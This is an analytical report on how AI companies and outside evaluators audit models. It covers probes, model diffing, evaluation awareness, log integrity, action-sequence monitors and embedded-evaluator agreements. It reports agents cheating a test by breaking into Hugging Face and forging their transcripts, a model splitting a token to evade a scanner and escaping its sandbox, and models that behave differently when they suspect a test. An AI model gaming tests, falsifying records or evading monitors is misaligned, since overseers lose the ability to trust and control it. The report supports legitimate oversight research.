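After an update, a company can use model diffing to compare the old and new models' activations. It runs thousands of ordinary sentences through both versions, subtracts one set of activations from the other and looks for recurring differences, which it might describe with a sparse autoencoder. If a feature for praising the user had an average strength of 0.2 in the old version and 0.9 in the new one, while most other features had barely changed, the company would have good reason to test for flattery. It wouldn't have had to think of flattery beforehand, which makes the method attractive for updates like OpenAI's in April 2025.

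Minder and colleagues tried this in 2025 by giving an AI agent the activation differences produced by fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. But these models had been fine-tuned on one narrow subject, which changes a small and readable part of the activations. OpenAI's April update combined several changes, so its effect on the activations might have been less distinct.

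The AuditBench results show that the type of training can strongly affect how often audits succeed. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. There may also be cheaper alternatives to model diffing, since Kempf and colleagues reported in 2026 that simple methods based on language models were competitive with it.

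A difference in activations also doesn't show that an update did harm. Taylor and colleagues let the team preparing the models give harmless ones odd behaviors, partly so that the investigators couldn't win just by detecting fine-tuning. An outside auditor can compare two versions only if the company has kept the old weights and gives the auditor access to both versions.

### Probes on live traffic

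A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one that detects deception, researchers collect activations while the model processes honest and deceptive text, then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. On new text, the probe computes the same weighted sum and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Scoring takes very little computation compared with running the model, so a company could score every response it serves.

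Probes can sometimes detect information that a model's answer leaves out. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a study by Basu and colleagues (2026) that found a 53-point gap in one clinical setting between the detection of hazards in a model's internals and in its output. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed many of those hazards.

Rare faults are still difficult to detect reliably. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of deceptive responses but also flags 1% of honest ones. In a million responses, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so only about one flag in 112 would be correct. Staff would need a second check to sort the flagged responses.

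The overall rate of flags could be more useful than any single flag. If the rate rose from 1% to 1.5% on the day the system prompt changed, the company would know to investigate, even if most of the flags were false. Probes could also help with the privacy problem that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025, because a company can count scores without anyone reading the conversations. After updating the weights, though, the company would need to test the probe again, since the same concept may no longer produce the same activations. A probe for deception won't find flattery unless flattery produces similar activations.

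### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is one reason release results can mislead. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, published with the AI auditing organisation AVERI in May 2026, argues that outside evaluators need access to model internals to deal with this.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The researchers edited the reasoning that o3 writes before it acts. Removing passages speculating that it was in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results show that o3's belief about being tested affected its conduct. An evaluator with ordinary access can't edit a model's reasoning.

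Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to tell whether it has recognised a test, because it can do so without writing it down. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. It found signs that the model was aware of a test but didn't write so in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in 0.8%. These methods can produce false alarms, so the 6.5% figure is an estimate.

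Apollo Research makes three recommendations:

- Evaluators should be able to read the model's full reasoning and its activations, fine-tune it, and test versions with fewer safeguards.
- If a company can suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Anthropic did this with two models and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased.
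- Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

Apollo also says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and significantly affects every black-box result. This may be a prudent rule, but it goes well beyond what the figures support. Apollo also has an interest in better access because it evaluates models for the leading companies.

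More realistic tests could solve part of the problem without access to the model's internals. In 2026 Anthropic gave its auditing agent system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. In scenarios about cheating on programming tasks, the share of test conversations that an AI judge mistook for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. These materials helped less when the scenario was implausible. Monitoring real traffic avoids the problem, but the company has to wait for a dangerous situation to arise.

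### Three levels of access and what they cost

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three access levels in January.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, with full reasoning, filters that can be switched off, and versions without safety training | System prompt, tools, outline of internal results | Minor updates and low-risk new models |
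| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log probabilities and classifier responses | Also evaluation methods and runtime settings | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and full access to classifiers | Also detailed training data and full internal reports | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to deploy depends on the result |

Even AL1 provides much more than an ordinary customer gets. It also gives evaluators at least 20 working days, whereas two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. At the time, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

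Using AL1 for minor updates would keep costs down, but the company has to know which updates are minor. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have only a small effect, but it made the model flatter users. AL1 would still have been enough to find the flattery if someone had tested for it, because the model did not hide it. AL1 might not be enough for a model that recognised tests or concealed an objective. A 20-day evaluation is also too slow for some changes. After only four days, Anthropic withdrew its instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short.

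Deeper access creates risks for the company. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders could use log probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and could use activations and gradients to reconstruct some of its weights. Evaluators who learn how to get past a safety classifier could leak the method or misuse it. Someone who works with several companies might also accidentally carry trade secrets between them. Preventing these problems takes staff time that the company may not have.

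The paper argues that companies can probably manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of who opened which file. An evaluator can also run tests on the company's servers without receiving a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, would prefer evaluators to work on site but considered this unfeasible at the time. They warn that remote evaluations could attract government-backed hackers. The effort and risk are easier to justify for a major release than for a weekly change to a prompt.

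*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper from 2026, argues that understanding a model's internals shouldn't be the deciding condition for deployment. It compares AI systems to surgeons, whom hospitals judge by training, supervised practice and results without knowing how their brains reach each decision. It argues that permission should cover a particular use and depend on independent checks, continued monitoring, a responsible organisation, a way to appeal and a way to withdraw the system. It treats the 53-point gap in the clinical study as a warning, because the hazard information inside the model didn't reliably lead to a correct answer.

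This objection mostly doesn't apply to Apollo's proposal, because Apollo asks for access to make tests more reliable and doesn't propose replacing the other checks. It applies more to a company that would approve an update because model diffing and probes had found nothing suspicious. A hospital couldn't learn from those results whether the new version interprets its nurses' abbreviations correctly.

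## What logs can show: the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Tests of a model's weights and answers show how it might behave, but after an incident a company has to find out what its system actually did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The agents left a huge written record, and three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining it.

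### Who investigated and which records they saw

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their findings and how far their evidence can be trusted. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

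OpenAI chose the dates in scope and agreed with the researchers on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting decisions. OpenAI ran its own inquiry at the same time and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, had advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings.

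The researchers didn't have the kind of standing access that OpenAI and Anthropic later promised evaluators, so they had to ask for records as they went along. On their first visit, at the end of July, they started with about 80 transcripts, each a log of one agent's session with its reasoning, its actions and the results it got back. OpenAI soon added about 200 more, along with 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up among themselves.

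OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the researchers took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find which agents had written them. Only three of the fifteen messages about the attack came from agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, in mid-August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule that included every test session that mentioned the board. The researchers then traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent, and 93 to the exact action.

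They conclude that these agents wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. The sample supports a figure a little above 95%, since if the true share were exactly 95%, a result this good would occur only about one time in 27. The method is useful well beyond this case because it lets an outsider check a company's selection of records against a second source.

### What the records established

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

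The agents were probably trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve within the rules, and the agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 mainly looked for information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly looked for solutions or other agents' records. An AI reviewer classified the agents' aims, and the researchers had no time to check its classifications closely.

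The agents' actions fit either motive, so the finding depends on their written reasoning. A model can leave things out of that reasoning, as Anthropic's tests for evaluation awareness showed. But these agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions and apparently did nothing to disguise their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" An agent that doesn't expect anyone to read its reasoning has less cause to fake it, so the text is somewhat better evidence.

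The researchers could not explain why a large group of agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They saw only one transcript from before July 7, and the period they reviewed ended on July 13, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded questions such as how training had produced this behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR had wanted investigations to cover these questions. According to The Decoder, it acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

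### Why AI agents did most of the reading

Reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks. Three people would need nearly ten weeks. Many messages also made no sense without the surrounding conversation. The transcripts were much longer, and many ran to several million tokens. Even a transcript of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, all 1,300 would take one person more than 30 working years.

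Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. They explained the context of each passage they picked out and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The researchers then read some of the passages themselves.

They describe the reviewing agents as often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's files a harmless-looking description, and the reviewing agent didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The reviewing agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much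 for three people to check.

Another problem was that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, so the researchers were relying on the model to report on copies of itself. They noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have caught any. They believe a competent human with enough time would have made few of these mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time they had without AI.

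A second reviewer from another company would reduce this risk, though two models can miss the same things. To estimate how much a reviewer misses, an investigator could hide 50 known examples in the transcripts and count how many the reviewer finds. The researchers have one informal result of this kind, because their search for falsified records missed an agent that they already knew had falsified some. They therefore treat the search's total of 96 agents as an underestimate.

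### What a log has to contain

The investigation shows how much each part of a log matters, because several parts were incomplete.

| Part of the log | What it lets an investigator establish | How it stood in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which system acted, and with which safeguards | Known for nearly all agents; OpenAI had switched off the cybersecurity filters for the test |
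| Prompt | What the agent was supposed to do | Available, and it ruled out the methods the agents used |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did | About 7% of transcripts contained false entries |
| Reasoning text | Why the agent did it | Present in every transcript |
| Time | What came first, and what could have caused what | Only the approximate start and end of each session |
| Identity | Which agent wrote or did something | Agents chose their own names; the fuller transcripts let the researchers trace them |

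The logs had no timestamps for individual actions, which made it hard to tell which agent discovered something and which copied it. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these times with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them. Agents occasionally saw the real time, for example when they ran a command that printed the date. If an agent saw 14:00 at its 200th step and 14:10 at its 220th, its 205th step probably took place at about 14:02:30. When the researchers hid known times and estimated them this way, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any.

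### Who can alter a log

At least 96 agents made their transcripts show a command or result that differed from the real one. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers can't rule out others, since a successful forgery would be hard to detect. Many agents also wanted to delete earlier entries, and some edited the log files they could reach. These edits didn't affect the investigation, because OpenAI had recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism. The record of the message board is slightly less certain, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held the board. The researchers think significant changes were unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

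Hashing makes later changes visible. Each new entry can include the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry 41 = H(text of entry 41 + hash of entry 40)

H is the function that computes the hash. If somebody edits or removes entry 40, the hash stored with entry 41 no longer matches. Recomputing that hash breaks the match at entry 42, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the company has to send the latest hash regularly to a party outside its control. An investigator can then recompute the chain and compare the result with the hash that party holds.

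A digital signature adds proof of origin. The writer signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The agents adopted this method after other agents impersonated them, and 19 of them had published keys on the message board by the end of July 13.

Neither technique guarantees that an entry is true. If an agent falsifies a command before the logging software records it, the software will hash and sign the false version. A second log can help if it records what the machine actually ran and the agent can't access it. The two logs would differ wherever an agent had swapped one command for another. A chain also won't reveal actions that the software never recorded. Most transcripts in this case had small gaps, often because a reset had wiped an agent's recent history.

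### Judging a whole sequence of actions

A company can also use logs while the system is running, to stop an agent before it does harm. Many safeguards examine one action at a time and allow it, block it or ask the user. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why such safeguards weren't enough for an OpenAI model built to work by itself for very long periods.

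During limited use inside the company, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the code contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them only when the program ran. The scanner checked for complete tokens, so it didn't detect the pieces. Each step could pass as ordinary programming, but the model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

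In another case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them to GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI's release tests had not covered this kind of persistence, and the company suspended access to the model.

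It then built a monitor that reads the sequence of actions so far and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This takes more computing power than checking single actions. In a session of 1,000 actions, a monitor that reread everything after each action would read 500,500 actions. Rereading after every 50 actions would reduce that to 10,500, but the model could take up to 49 more actions before the next check.

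OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and one of its examples looks more serious than that. In it, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. The replay also reused known failures, so it is weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new ones. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following several weeks.

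The agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face divided the work. One found credentials, others used them, and organisers handed out assignments. Reading one agent's whole session would therefore have missed part of what happened. A monitor for this kind of activity has to link sessions, which requires identities and times, some of which were missing from the transcripts.

### Finding patterns in ordinary conversations

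Most logs of a deployed system contain ordinary people's conversations, which a company shouldn't read freely. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying them in bulk. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few people, since a rare topic might identify somebody. Anthropic's staff can then see how common a use is without opening the conversations.

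Clio found a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, and only the pattern across accounts revealed the network. Anthropic later used the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude.

Clustering is good at detecting changes in use. If questions about drug doses rose from 1% to 4% of conversations in a month, the company would know it needed a better test of medical answers. Clustering is less suited to finding faults like Anthropic's routing error, because the misrouted requests had no topic in common.

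### Re-running old conversations on a new model

OpenAI uses past conversations to predict what a new model will do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method:

1. Software removes names and other identifying details from recent conversations.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discards the old model's reply.
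3. The new model writes a reply in its place.
4. Another model grades the new replies for unwanted behaviour, and the share that fail becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders measure real conversations, so the company can check the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate the researchers later measured. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be between about 7 and 15 in 100,000. The new models also had little reason to suspect a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the re-run conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

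*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports mixed results. In 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's existing test, built from difficult prompts, did so 7 times. But for GPT-5.4, in one of the comparisons the researchers had registered in advance, the method was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They explain that many rates had barely moved, and that the method was closer than this assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that did change substantially. That is encouraging, although a company can't know before release which behaviours will change that much. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also included a software improvement made after the model's release, so they weren't entirely predictions.

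The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they expect they can fix. An error in the graders would be harder to notice, because if a grader misses half the cases both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are too low.

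Agents are harder to simulate, because re-running one could mean sending real commands to real systems. OpenAI instead had another model make up the tools' responses, and tried this on 120,000 sessions recorded by its own employees. The simulated responses were easy to distinguish from real sessions when that model had little information, but a judge could barely do better than guessing when the model had the original session, the files as they were at the time, and a database of past tool responses.

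The method usually misses rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testers still have to look for such failures deliberately.

Nothing in the procedure requires a new model, so a company could use it before changing a system prompt or a filter.

### Conversations that companies don't keep or can't use

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. For the main study they also left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, the programming tool Codex and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. A hospital that reaches the same model through the API can't assume the rates apply to its nurses' questions.

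Outsiders usually can't see these conversations, so OpenAI also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Forecasts based on 100,000 of them were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. OpenAI reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. An outside auditor could use WildChat to notice that a behaviour was common, but not to check whether it had stayed below a strict limit.

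Deleting logs protects people from leaks and misuse, but it limits how far back an investigation can go. Anthropic was still fixing its 2025 serving faults more than five weeks after the first one began. A 30-day limit on keeping logs would have erased the first week's records by then. A company can reduce this problem by keeping less sensitive data longer, such as model versions, settings, error counts and classifier scores. It can also keep a hash of each deleted conversation. If a customer later produces a copy, the company can use the hash to check whether it is genuine. The company should add a secret random value before hashing, or someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess.

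Some business customers don't let the provider store their requests. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it passes through and keep only the totals, but it can't check the text later for anything the classifier didn't measure. These customers have to keep their own logs if they want to investigate a failure. Their logs will show the request and the answer, but usually not the provider's routing, filters or hidden reasoning, so a full account would need records from both sides.

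## Evaluators inside the companies: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Most outside evaluators come to an AI company because it is about to release a model, but the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in came to OpenAI because of an incident. Earlier in 2026, METR had tried assessing companies on a fixed date, regardless of releases or incidents. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.

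### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the four weeks from February 16 to March 16. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR studied the AI agents that these companies use for their own work, which can run on unreleased models. It assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without anyone knowing about it or permitting it.

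The assessment had five steps:

1. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chain of thought. It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.
2. METR tested the models and added evidence from public models, system cards, published research and a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, in which testers play the attacker.
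3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in that period, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

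Scheduling checks by date rather than by release makes sense because a company may use a new model internally for months before selling it, or change how it monitors its agents without releasing anything. A test of the product at release could miss both. The July break-in, for instance, mainly involved a model that OpenAI used only internally. But a four-week assessment also goes out of date. METR tentatively planned the next one for late 2026, so if a company had weakened its monitoring in April, METR might not have found out for more than half a year.

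The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements. They still had a good deal of influence over it. Any of them could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so the public would not know if a fifth company had joined in February and dropped out after reading a bad private report. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

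These pressures would all tend to make the report more favorable to the companies, so its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is easier to trust than the reassuring half of its conclusion. A customer also can't use the report to tell which company monitors its agents best.

### Why testing before a release was not enough

OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, from November 2025, describes the usual arrangement. Since GPT-4, outside teams have tested early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) before the model's release. For GPT-5, they supplemented OpenAI's own tests by assessing the model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack, among other things.

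Outside teams often have little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

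More time would have solved only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for looking beyond the final checkpoint. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

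Apollo says that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That is a good argument against relying on such tests, but it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have caught the incident. The agents' message board had been active for less than a week when the attack ended, so an evaluator would have had to read the relevant logs during that time.

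### The September pledges and Anthropic's first evaluator

Anthropic pledged in September to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. On September 12, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the newsletter thezvi. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters, and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

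Later that month, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. It did not specify how to carry out the evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the day after the signing, warned that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

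Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. An evaluator from Accenture who found a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product that colleagues were promoting to customers. This conflict of interest doesn't show that Faculty would soften its findings, but the companies did not address it in their press releases.

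Refusing payment removes only some of these conflicts. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it gets free use of their products and access to models that outsiders otherwise cannot test. METR wrote that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Even with no fee to lose, an evaluator that publishes bad news could lose the access its research depends on.

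*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and requiring a cooling-off period for people moving between companies and auditors. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It suggests an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

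### The October dispute over publication

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the private discussions told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Possible precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

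The second precaution would make it harder to compare companies. METR assessed four companies over the same four weeks, which it could not have done with embedded staff if a rule like this had covered whole organisations. If the rule had covered only individuals, METR would have needed a separate team for each company.

Trade secrets and safety findings are also hard to separate. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company's models cheat because of how the company rewards them in training. The details of the rewards are the evidence for the finding, but they would also help a rival. The company could object to publishing them in good faith, but outsiders could not tell whether the objection was sincere.

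Both companies replied to the report. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but for new firms Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports. One source agreed that the talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

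Anthropic's rule for new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge, because a company that can refuse to approve a report has editorial control over it. The power to redact is narrower, because it lets a company remove evidence but not the conclusion, and readers who know about the redaction can give the conclusion less weight.

Evaluators had already set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. No law requires a company to accept these terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

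### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Their agreements with OpenAI differ considerably.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine their developers' controls, and would anyone notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and what do they miss? | What do model internals reveal during training? |
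| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data and records, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, evaluations and results, transcripts, safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Duration | Four months, with six people | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Contact with staff | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Not reported | Researchers OpenAI approves | Works for an audience of OpenAI researchers |
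| Publication | Two reports, after redaction | Findings, after redaction | One report, after redaction, on released models only | Some findings as the work progresses |

Alignment here means that a model pursues the aims its developers intended. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run and change its searches as it learns more. Its first assessment would not cover misbehaviour that appeared only in another run or only after training. METR had proposed something broader in October. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted a comprehensive way to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. Ideally, evaluators would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee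 studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

Goodfire's job is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to find and fix faults in training. This may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less to rely on. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work.

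### What the assessors may publish

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rules on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the pilot.

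A stricter rule applies to what employees say in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from office rumours, but an engineer's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

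Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce will report which extra access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report.

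However, Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction between releases, because the newest model in use at the company may be internal-only. The committee could learn of a problem with such a model and act on it without the public ever being told.

These terms are still better than those of an earlier pilot review. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring during that review, which ran from July 21 to August 11, and that they had not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

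### Whether this was employee-like access

Many researchers objected that the November agreements fell far short of Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

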